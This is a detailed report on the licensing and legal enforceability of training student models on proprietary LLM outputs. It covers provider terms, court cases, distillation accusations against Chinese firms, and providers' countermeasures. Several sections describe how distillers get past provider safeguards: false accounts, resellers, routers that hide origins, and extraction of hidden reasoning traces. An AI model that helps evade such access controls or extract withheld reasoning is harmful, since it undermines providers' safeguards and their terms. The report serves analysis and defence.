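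Pandit and colleagues describe the other five services as prohibiting training on outputs. That is too broad for OpenAI, whose clause covers only competing models. They also observe that the terms don't distinguish commercial use from non-commercial or hobby use, so a student project or a free release gets no automatic exemption.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, January 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It concentrated on prohibited uses such as weapons development and surveillance, and didn't compare the clauses on training, but its results help to explain why these checks take time. Google's rules were spread over Gemini API terms, general API terms and a policy on prohibited uses, so it was hard to tell which applied. Davidson and colleagues also call for a standard "research use" addendum to such terms. Until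 providers adopt one, a university group should assume that it is bound like any other customer.

Neither comparison shows what xAI allows. Pandit and colleagues left xAI for later work, and Davidson and colleagues report that its terms particularly emphasise who owns generated content. Owning outputs doesn't imply permission to train on them, so a group considering Grok as a teacher should check the current terms for a separate training clause.

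The table applies the wording of the other four providers' terms for developers to three possible projects.

| Project | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker used only in-house | Allowed as an exception | Probably allowed, but authorisation is safer | Allowed unless it competes | Allowed |
| Answer checker released to the public | Allowed only if it doesn't compete | Probably allowed, but authorisation is safer | Allowed unless it competes | Allowed |
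| Mathematics student released to the public | Barred if it competes, which is likely | Barred without permission | Barred if it competes, which is likely | Allowed |

Permission to train on a model's outputs can depend on where the model is hosted. Mistral released its Mixtral model under the Apache licence, so anyone may train on solutions from a downloaded copy, but the terms of Mistral's own chat service, Le Chat, prohibit training on outputs.

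### Datasets with conflicting or missing terms

A dataset's licence covers only the rights its makers hold. A typical mathematics dataset contains problems written by contest organisers or forum users, solutions generated by a model, and the makers' own selection and formatting. The makers can license their own contribution under Apache 2.0, for example, but this doesn't grant rights in other people's problems or release the makers from terms they agreed to with the teacher model's provider.

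s1K is a clear example. Muennighoff and colleagues released it under an open licence, but generated its traces with Gemini, whose terms bar the development of competing models. The project later published an updated set, s1K-1.1, with DeepSeek-R1 traces for the same 1,000 questions. This removed the conflict over the traces. However, the team had used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the questions by subject, which then guided the selection. Replacing the solutions didn't remove that step.

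OpenAI's terms raise a similar problem for many older sets. MetaMathQA contains text from GPT-3.5, and part of MathInstruct comes from GPT-4. Both date from 2023, when OpenAI's terms already barred using its models' output to develop competing models. Developers have since copied such sets into larger mixtures, often keeping only the licence label from the download page.

A company that downloads one of these sets has not necessarily accepted the teacher's terms. If it has an account with the same provider, the exact wording determines whether its own contract covers the downloaded solutions:

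- **OpenAI, March 2023:** The ban covers "output from the Services", which could include solutions that another customer generated.
- **OpenAI, May 2025:** The ban covers "Output", which the agreement defines as responses to the customer's own input. It states separately that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. On this wording, a downloaded solution appears to fall outside the ban.
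- **Google, April 2025:** The ban covers use of "the Services" to develop competing models. Someone who only downloads a file of Gemini traces isn't using the service.
- **Anthropic:** The Usage Policy bars using "outputs" for training and doesn't limit this to the user's own.

These are interpretations of the terms, and a provider might argue for a broader one. The people who generated the solutions are in a weaker position because they accepted the terms. Anthropic's ban on supporting a third party could also cover publishing Claude's solutions so that others can train competing models on them.

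OpenMathInstruct-1, a 2024 paper by Toshniwal and colleagues at NVIDIA, avoided this problem by using Mixtral, a permissively licensed model, as the teacher. The paper noted that large datasets such as MetaMathQA depended on proprietary models with restrictive terms. Its own dataset contains 1.8 million Mixtral solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. The best student trained on it scored 84.6% on GSM8K and 50.7% on MATH, competitive with the best students of GPT models at the time. That student was built on Code Llama, so it was still subject to Meta's Llama 2 licence.

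Copying datasets makes these conflicts harder to see. Suppose one group publishes 50,000 GPT-4 solutions with a non-commercial licence and a warning about OpenAI's terms. A second group merges them with 200,000 solutions from open-weight models and mentions the warning only in a paper's appendix. A third removes duplicates and uploads the result, selecting "MIT" as the licence. The final page omits the original licence and warning, and if the second group didn't keep each row labelled with its source, nobody can easily remove the GPT-4 solutions.

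Before using a merged dataset, a developer should trace each part to its first release and compare its original licence with the current label. If the source of some rows is unknown, it may be cheaper to keep the problems that are cleared for use and generate new solutions with a permissively licensed teacher. At the illustrative prices used earlier, that would cost much less than replacing a student model already on sale.

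### An R1 dataset, a Llama base and a commercial release

Suppose a company wants to sell a mathematics tutor. It downloads a set of solutions that another group generated by running DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines. The set has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with credit. The company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on it, sells online access to the student and lets schools download the weights.

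| Layer | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Teacher: DeepSeek-R1, MIT License | Nothing, because the product contains none of R1's weights |
| Problems | Confirm that the original sources allow commercial use |
| Dataset: CC BY 4.0 | If it shares the set or an adapted version, credit the makers, link to the licence and note any changes |
| Base model: name | Begin the student's name with "Llama" |
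| Base model: display | Show "Built with Llama" prominently on the website, in the interface or in the documentation |
| Base model: files | Give schools a copy of the Llama 3.1 licence and include Meta's copyright notice in a "Notice" text file |
| Base model: use | Follow Meta's acceptable use policy and applicable law |
| Base model: liability | Cover Meta against third-party claims that arise from the company's use or distribution of Llama |
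| Base model: size limit | Get separate permission if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 |

Nearly all the duties come from the base model. Those under the CC BY licence are less certain than the table suggests, because people disagree about whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. Crediting the dataset's makers in the model's documentation takes little effort and means the company doesn't have to rely on either answer. Laws on disclosing training data may add duties, depending on where the company sells the product.

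The company also can't release the whole student under the MIT License, because Meta's conditions still apply. DeepSeek released the R1 family under the MIT License but noted that the 8B student came from a base model with the Llama 3.1 licence. That student's name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, includes "Llama", but not at the beginning as Meta's rule requires. A company that starts from that student should put "Llama" at the beginning of its own model's name.

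Changing only the base model, to Qwen2.5-7B, would remove all of Meta's conditions. The company would have to include the Apache licence and existing notices with the downloadable weights and mark the files it had changed. These duties wouldn't arise if it offered only the online service, because they apply to distributing copies. Meta's naming and display rules, by contrast, also cover models that a company makes available through a service.

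Changing the training data can matter just as much. If the company added 2,000 solutions it had generated with Gemini, Google's ban on developing competing models would probably cover the whole project, no matter how small a share of the training set they made up. If it added solutions from Llama 3.3 to the Qwen version's training data, the student's name would again have to begin with "Llama".

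## Whether a ban on training on outputs can be enforced

If a customer trains a competing model on a provider's outputs, the provider can close the account. It is unsettled whether the provider could also win damages or an injunction. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that model makers had suspended some accounts but had never sought either remedy to enforce their terms. *License to Distill*, a 2026 analysis by the investment firm Variant, still treats such a lawsuit as hypothetical. Lawyers therefore have to argue from older, mostly American cases about databases, websites and software.

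Variant distinguishes between obtaining a model's outputs and training on them. A provider may object to how someone obtained the outputs, for example through false accounts or by returning after a ban, or only to a customer with an honest account using them to build a rival. Variant considers the claims about access much stronger than the claims about training. The firm has a stake in the answer because it sees distillation as a check on the largest AI companies, but Henderson and Lemley draw a similar distinction between copying unprotected information and gaining access to it.

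### Copyright in a model's solutions

Copyright would be a provider's most useful claim because it applies even to people who never agreed to the provider's terms. But US copyright protects only works of human authorship, and the Copyright Office has repeatedly confirmed that AI-generated text doesn't qualify on its own. A solution written entirely by a model therefore probably has no copyright. Even if it did, OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't own it, because they assign their rights in outputs to the customer.

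A provider could argue instead that the outputs derive from its weights or its training data. Variant considers both arguments weak. An automatic process sets the weights, which work more like machinery than writing. A creatively selected and arranged collection of training data can have copyright, but the model's answers don't reproduce that selection, and most of the texts belong to other people.

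Copyright gives mathematics little protection, even when a person writes it. It covers the way an author expresses something, but not facts, procedures or methods, so anyone may use a proof technique they learned from a textbook. Under a rule called merger, the wording is also unprotected if there are only a few ways to express the idea. This rule would usually apply to two lines of routine algebra. It wouldn't apply to a long explanation with its own examples, but copyright in that explanation wouldn't stop a reader from explaining the same method in new words.

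The lack of copyright also weakens a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical barriers around copyrighted works. A distiller who gets past a provider's block violates that law only if the block protects a copyrighted work.

### What Thomson Reuters v. Ross changes

Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to decide whether fair use covers AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw.

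Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross hired another company to prepare training material, and that company's writers copied thousands of headnotes to frame legal questions. Ross then trained its search engine to match the questions with passages from opinions.

According to Justia's collection of case summaries, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), the judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. They rejected fair use because Ross's purpose was highly commercial and hardly transformative, and because the copying was substantial and harmed both the value of the headnotes and potential markets for them.

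A provider could point out that a distiller, like Ross, uses a rival's text to build a competing product. Variant, writing before the appeal ruling, called the trial court's decision against Ross probably the best answer Anthropic would have to a fair use defence. However, people wrote the headnotes that Ross used, and if a teacher model's solutions have no copyright, the distiller doesn't need a fair use defence.

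The ruling matters more for the problems and solutions that people wrote. A company that trains a commercial mathematics tutor on a competitor's written explanations would be in a position much like Ross's. Light rewording might not protect that company, or a group that has a model rephrase copyrighted contest problems, because the trial court found the questions so close to the headnotes that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Paying another company to do the copying didn't protect Ross either.

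The decision's reach is disputed. Among federal trial courts, it binds only those in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and stressed that it didn't involve generative AI. Ross's system found existing opinions and wrote nothing new. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. In 2025 two trial courts, in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, accepted fair use defences for training generative models on books.

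*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got merger wrong. That criticism matters for mathematics because a short problem can often be worded in only a few ways. If copyright protects a headnote that closely follows a judge's point, it may also protect a contest problem. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* suggests that the 2025 trial ruling could be important for fact-like works with "thin" copyright, which protects them mainly against close copying, but that the case's unusual facts could limit the ruling's influence.

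### Breach of contract

A provider can sue a customer for breach of contract without holding a copyright, but it must prove that the customer accepted the terms. A customer who ticked a box to open an account probably did. Variant thinks Anthropic's terms probably form a valid contract, so the dispute would be about whether a court should enforce them.

The distiller's best defence against a training ban is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on subjects reserved for federal law. Copyright is such a subject, while state law governs contracts. A distiller could argue that the provider gave away the text, then used a contract to forbid copying it into a training set. Because every customer must accept the same clause, it works much like a copyright that Congress never granted. This defence can succeed even if the text has no copyright, because preemption depends on the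 kind of claim, not on whether a copyright claim would succeed.

The usual reply is that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg, an appeals court enforced a software licence that limited the use of telephone listings, even though copyright didn't protect them. In Bowers v. Baystate, another appeals court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions). Henderson and Lemley warn that whether such claims survive depends on the region of the country, and that recent decisions have made preemption a greater threat to them.

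X Corp. sued Bright Data for automatically collecting data from X, a practice known as scraping, and selling it. According to Variant, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim. X had described only harm from the copying and sale of the data, and the court held that federal law preempted a claim for that harm. A provider that sues over false accounts would likewise have to show a loss caused by the access itself, which could be difficult if the customer paid for every token.

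In the second case, Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its site in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic argued that the claims were copyright claims and belonged in federal court. In March 2026 a federal court disagreed and sent the case back to a state court. One of Reddit's claims survived because it concerned bypassed safeguards and misrepresentation as well as copying. The decision settled only where the case would be heard, but its reasoning would help a provider that sued over false accounts. If Anthropic brought such a suit, it would have to defend its own terms with the kind of argument it opposed here.

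Negotiated contracts protect providers better than standard terms do. Courts are less willing to override a bargain between two companies with lawyers, and such a contract can require the customer to impose the same restrictions on its own users. A company with a signed enterprise agreement therefore has weaker defences than a university group with an ordinary account.

A distiller could also challenge the training ban under competition law. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but a condition that stops every buyer from using the product to compete is easier to contest. The distiller would have to prove that the clause harms competition, not just the distiller's own project. It could point out that most of the large providers have similar clauses, but the argument is weaker because a new competitor can train on strong open-weight teachers instead.

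A contract binds only its parties, a rule called privity, so a contract claim is difficult to bring against someone who bought the outputs from a reseller. The provider could sue the reseller for breaking its terms, but to hold the buyer liable it would have to show that the buyer and reseller had acted together. It might also claim that the buyer induced the breach, although preemption could defeat that claim too.

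### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights and training methods can qualify, but a distiller sees only the outputs. The provider would therefore have to argue that a large collection of outputs reveals those secrets, an argument no court has yet accepted.

In Kewanee Oil (1974), the Supreme Court recognised reverse engineering as a fair way to learn a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows it, but prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy or electronic espionage.

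Legal Layer makes the case for providers in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, an article for software developers. It argues that people have a right to reverse engineer a product only if they hold it free of restrictions, and that customers who call a model over the internet never hold it that way because the service comes with conditions. On this view, someone who knowingly breaks a ban on distillation loses the protection for reverse engineering, and someone who also gets around technical controls has used improper means.

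The closest precedent is Compulife v. Newman. A competitor used automated programs to take tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website and rebuild the database behind it. Anyone could get a single quote for free, but the court held that the whole collection could be a trade secret because nobody could have gathered it by hand. An appeals court upheld the finding of liability in 2024.

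Distillation looks much more like reverse engineering, because a teacher's solution to a geometry problem isn't part of its weights in the way that each quote was part of the secret database. The student learns to behave like the teacher without recovering those weights, and it may have a completely different design.

Legal Layer also addresses the objection that its theory lets a company cancel a right under federal law by adding a line to its standard terms. It concedes that a court might treat the matter purely as a breach of contract if the access was honest and only the use was forbidden. That narrower position is easier to defend. A trade secret claim is plausible against someone who used false accounts or evaded limits, but doubtful against an ordinary paying customer.

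The number of requests may also matter. Anthropic has alleged campaigns totalling more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The 80,000 traces in the earlier costing example are half a percent of that, so a small mathematics project looks less like an attempt to reconstruct a whole model, though no court has set a threshold.

Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify as trade secrets than visible answers, because the provider withholds the traces but sends the answers to its customers. The traces also have obvious value for training. Someone who tricks a model into printing them probably takes a greater legal risk than someone who saves the solutions it normally displays.

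### Computer misuse and other claims about access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that misusing information you are entitled to access doesn't violate the CFAA. A customer with a valid account who ignores a training ban is therefore unlikely to violate the CFAA.

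In scraping cases, courts have accepted that once a provider has clearly ended a person's access to a password-protected service, that person acts without authorisation by returning, including through a false account. To sue, the provider must also prove at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts count the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening defences, while others require harm to the computer system itself. A provider that clearly bans users and records what each investigation costs would have a better case.

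Two older kinds of claim, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels, are less promising. Unjust enrichment covers benefits gained unfairly at another's expense. A court dismissed such a claim against Meta because it rested only on the copying of books, but Reddit's case suggests that a claim based on deception has a better chance. Trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's property, in this case servers. It usually requires harm to the servers, and a customer who pays for each request is using capacity the provider wanted to sell.

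### The case against enforcement and the replies to it

Henderson and Lemley doubt that the restrictions are legally enforceable, and conclude that there are good reasons not to enforce many of them. They compare the providers to a dictionary publisher that tries to control how readers use the words they look up. Enforcing a provider's terms could discourage honest research, limit competition and create something like copyright in material that nobody owns. They expect courts to be less likely to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses such as disinformation. They admit that weak terms leave model makers with fewer ways to prevent misuse, but want legislators to decide which uses of AI to restrict.

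They also point out that AI companies trained their models on other people's work, generally without permission, and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. Variant thinks this inconsistency would hurt Anthropic in court. In Bartz, Anthropic defended training on books as fair use, and the court agreed, although it later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that Anthropic had obtained books from pirate sources. If Anthropic argued for a narrower fair use rule against a distiller, authors could quote that argument in their own lawsuits.

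A provider's inconsistency is awkward but doesn't excuse a distiller who opened false accounts. In the Bartz case, the court treated training separately from the way Anthropic had obtained the books, and a provider could reply that it is asking for the same distinction when it objects to false accounts. That argument is much weaker as a defense of a ban that applies to honest customers.

Henderson and Lemley's argument is therefore strongest against training bans in standard terms. It is weaker against rules about identity, passwords and limits, which concern conduct more than copying. A ban can also have commercial effects whether or not a court would enforce it. Legal Layer suggests that anyone buying or licensing a model ask the seller to guarantee that no part of the model's training broke another company's terms. A developer who can't honestly give that guarantee may lose the sale.

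### Training on a model that was itself distilled

Suppose a company breaks Anthropic's terms by training a model on Claude's outputs, then releases the weights under the MIT License. A second group downloads the model and trains a student on that model's solutions. This is indirect distillation, and Anthropic would have few good legal claims against the second group.

The second group got nothing from Anthropic's service, so it did not access the service improperly. Even if it has its own Anthropic account, terms about Claude's outputs don't obviously cover the outputs of another company's model. Copyright would be the natural basis for a claim against someone with no contract, but it probably doesn't protect Claude's outputs.

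The remaining option is a trade secret claim. A person who receives a secret can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired it improperly. Legal Layer considers this hard to prove when the data has been published, cleaned and mixed with other material. A public accusation against the first company might help show that the group had reason to know, but Anthropic would still have to prove the accusation and explain how the data remained secret when anyone can download it.

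Legal Layer goes further and warns that people who download a model inherit its developer's licence violations. This is hard to reconcile with privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties, if the violation is a breach of contract. The concern is more serious if the downloaded model contains weights under a restrictive licence, such as Meta's. The MIT License also doesn't guarantee that the model's maker respected other people's rights, so the second group would have to bear the cost of any dispute.

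Variant expects American AI companies to turn their attention to domestic competitors that distil open Chinese models, and gives Thinking Machines' Inkling model as an example. This account of Inkling's training comes from Variant, not Thinking Machines. Even if it is accurate, distilling an open Chinese model isn't evidence of wrongdoing. An American provider would have to show that the Chinese model was trained on its own model's outputs, that this exposed a trade secret, and that Thinking Machines knew or should have known this.

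### The European Union and China

EU law also treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a trade secret and lets a contract prohibit it. The copyright rules differ more. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, including commercial AI training, unless the rights holder has opted out. A machine-readable notice on a website is enough to opt out. Because the exception requires lawful access, someone who uses false credentials can't rely on it. For a mathematics project, the exception matters most when the project collects problems and solutions that people wrote.

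The EU also has a separate right that protects investment in databases, with no close US equivalent. Legal Layer suggests that a provider might use it against large-scale extraction. That seems doubtful for model outputs, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that the right covers investment in gathering or checking existing material, not in creating new material. The right is more likely to protect a publisher's large bank of contest problems gathered from many sources.

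Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in AI-generated work. In Li v. Liu (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man had copyright in an image he made with an AI model, because of his choices in prompting and adjusting it. The right went to the user, not the model's designer, so the reasoning wouldn't give a provider copyright in its customers' outputs. An American provider could instead sue a Chinese distiller in the United States, but Variant expects that the provider could rarely enforce a judgment against a company in China.

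### A paying user, a buyer and an operator of false accounts

Suppose three companies each train a student model on 80,000 mathematics solutions from the same proprietary model and release the student publicly. The first company generates the solutions through one API account in its own name. The second buys them from a reseller and has no account with the provider. The third generates them through 200 false accounts after the provider has banned it. The table gives estimates of how strong the provider's claims against each company would be under US law.

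| Claim | Paying user | Buyer of resold outputs | Operator of false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Breach of the training ban | Plausible, but open to preemption | Weak, because the buyer agreed to nothing | Plausible, but open to preemption |
| Breach of access rules | None if it followed them | Mainly against the reseller | Strong if the provider can show a loss |
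| Trade secrets | Doubtful | Possible if the buyer knew or should have known of improper access | Plausible but untested |
| Computer misuse | Weak | Weak | Strong if losses reach $5,000 |

The paying user's most likely penalty is losing its account. It has respectable defences against a lawsuit, but they rest on unsettled law, and it would lose many of them if it returned under another name after a ban. Getting written permission from the provider, or using an open-weight teacher, would avoid the problem.

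The buyer's legal risk depends on what it knew and what it asked for. A company that finds the solutions in an existing catalogue is safer than one that commissions a reseller to collect them, because a commission makes it easier to argue that the two acted together. A suspiciously low price or a seller's refusal to name the source account could later count as reason to know that something was wrong. Before paying, the buyer should get the seller to state in writing where the solutions came from and to promise to cover the buyer's losses from any claim.

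A provider has the strongest claims against an operator of false accounts, whose concealment would make an innocent explanation hard to believe. The provider could realistically sue an operator based in the United States without asking a court to decide whether training on outputs is lawful. Blocking the accounts may be the only effective remedy against an operator abroad.

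## Accusations of unauthorised distillation and the responses to them

Providers have mostly responded to unauthorised distillation by publicly accusing companies, closing accounts and asking the US government to act. Nearly all the accused companies are Chinese. Most of the evidence comes from the American companies that made the accusations, and some have published more of it than others.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

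The dispute became public soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation, and David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had observed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

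DeepSeek answered in exchanges with reviewers, published in September 2025 alongside its *Nature* paper on R1. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't check either company's account, because OpenAI did not publish its evidence and R1's training data can't be determined from its weights.

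OpenAI repeated the accusation in February 2026, in a statement to the House Select Committee on China. It said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. If true, this would show that employees broke OpenAI's rules, but not which DeepSeek models were trained on the outputs or how much those models improved as a result.

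### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation the same month. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 false accounts, to three Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had got around this by using resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
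|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which may not look unusual, so Anthropic searched for patterns across accounts. It reported that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests, and that the requests' metadata could be traced to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

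These grounds for attribution are specific, although Anthropic summarised them without releasing the underlying records. The totals are less certain than the attributions. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to judge which requests to count.

Mathematics hardly features in the accusation. DeepSeek's requests were the most likely to include it, and they made up about 1% of the total. Even if all of them had produced mathematics solutions, the collection would be about a fifth the size of the mathematics part of OpenThoughts3. The other 99% were mainly for coding and tool use, which Anthropic regards as Claude's most distinctive strengths. A company that can train by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers also has less need for a rival's mathematics solutions.

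Anthropic accused Alibaba of unauthorised distillation in June 2026 and published much larger numbers in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives totals for five of the seven companies Anthropic named. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
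|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for those two weeks was about 80 times its February figure. The new totals don't separate mathematics from other tasks, so February's small share may not hold for the later traffic.

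### OpenAI and Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to collect its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

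These numbers are much smaller than Anthropic's, but full traces are more useful for training than ordinary answers, and they also matter for the legal argument about trade secrets. In July, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) had stated that the case for providers would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. OpenAI's account is such evidence, though it doesn't include the number of complete traces the operators obtained.

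OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it did not know whether the rest was connected. It gave no technical grounds for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. Readers therefore have less information for judging this accusation than they had for Anthropic's in February.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

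Three US agencies had already made a broader accusation on 8 September. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that Chinese companies had been using false accounts and resellers to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said this could save the companies research, computing power and electricity.

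A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". The agencies' list differs from Anthropic's, which includes Xiaomi. An advisory from three agencies carries more weight than one company's complaint, but EconoTimes points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

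Anthropic says that the rapid advances of the companies it accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called distillation part of the reason for China's progress. According to Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Distillation would help explain how companies with much less computing power stay so close.

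Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, makes the stronger claim that China has chosen to stay six to twelve months behind the United States, spend 5% to 10% as much, and overtake it when American investment falters. A steady lag fits a strategy of copying each new model after its release, but it also fits companies that read the same published research and need extra time because they have fewer chips.

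The traffic counts are a poor guide to what a model learned from the exchanges. In the s1 and LIMO experiments, a thousand or fewer good examples greatly improved a strong base model but did little for an older one. What a company gains also depends on the content of its requests.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven. Some data from the leading model can greatly improve a capability that a company has no established way to train. But Lambert considers most distillation fairly benign. Developers often use a model to process and refine data they already have, and several providers' models can do that work. A million exchanges used to clean documents would transfer much less of Claude's ability than a million complete coding sessions.

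The exchanges in Anthropic's September figures took place between March and July 2026, so they can't have contributed to R1 or any other model released before March 2026. Sokhansanj used the February figures to question the link between distillation and success, because DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax but made one of China's strongest models. The July figure weakens that argument only for DeepSeek's later models.

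DeepSeek's trial with Qwen2-Math-7B showed that reinforcement learning can produce mathematical reasoning without a reasoning model as teacher. The trial doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also used OpenAI's outputs to train R1.

Chinese companies can also catch up by means other than distillation. CNAS (2026), a report from an American security think tank, lists two alongside it, industrial espionage and getting more computing power. Companies can get more computing power by smuggling chips, renting foreign hardware or making chips in China. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. China also has many AI researchers. In a sample of authors from a leading AI conference in 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

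Distillation is also too common to explain the progress of Chinese companies alone. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that much of the training data for NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models comes from Chinese open-weight models. The mathematics sets built with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are examples. American developers therefore benefit from Chinese models too, although they can do so under licences that allow it.

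The most direct test would be to train copies of a company's base model with and without the disputed outputs. Only the accused companies could do this with their own data, but outsiders could run a similar experiment on an open-weight base model. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities. Without such experiments, the evidence indicates that distillation probably helped several Chinese companies, most plausibly in coding and tool use, but it isn't enough to estimate how much, and little of it bears on mathematics.

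### Providers' defences and their costs

Anthropic's first defences, described in February 2026, were stricter identity checks, exchanges of information with other companies, and programs that look for distillation patterns. The stricter checks applied to educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators of false accounts had exploited these routes most. A university group may therefore have to prove its identity more thoroughly, even if it doesn't plan to train a model.

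Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, focuses on protecting hidden reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that this is because a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Anthropic has restricted which accounts and models can reuse Claude's reasoning and added classifiers that block attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. The company has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

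Anthropic says that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's other figure, that they extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two ranges are equivalent, so the second figure doesn't show an additional improvement. Both are early estimates that would exclude any successful operator Anthropic hasn't identified. The second figure counts only reasoning, so distillers may still be able to collect the visible solutions.

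Legitimate users bear part of the cost:

- **Integrations:** Some developers had to change their software because of the new restrictions on reasoning.
- **Wrongly blocked requests:** Anthropic puts these at fewer than 0.1% of benign requests. A group that sends 80,000 prompts could lose up to 80 of them at that rate, and more if its prompts resemble a distiller's.
- **Charges:** Since 24 September 2026, customers have had to pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic charges only when the safeguard involved has an error rate below 0.1%.

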